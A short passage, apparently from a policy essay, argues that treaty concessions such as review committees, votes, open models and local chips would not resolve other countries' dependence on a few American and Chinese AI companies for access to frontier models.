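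None of these concessions would resolve the complaint about access. A committee could review a decision to withdraw a model, but an American president who thought the model dangerous would switch it off before the committee met. A treaty meant to prevent disasters would have to allow that. A vote is also unlikely to require a Chinese company to publish its next model.

Open models and local chips would reduce the damage, but countries that need the newest models would still depend on a few American and Chinese companies, as they do without a treaty.
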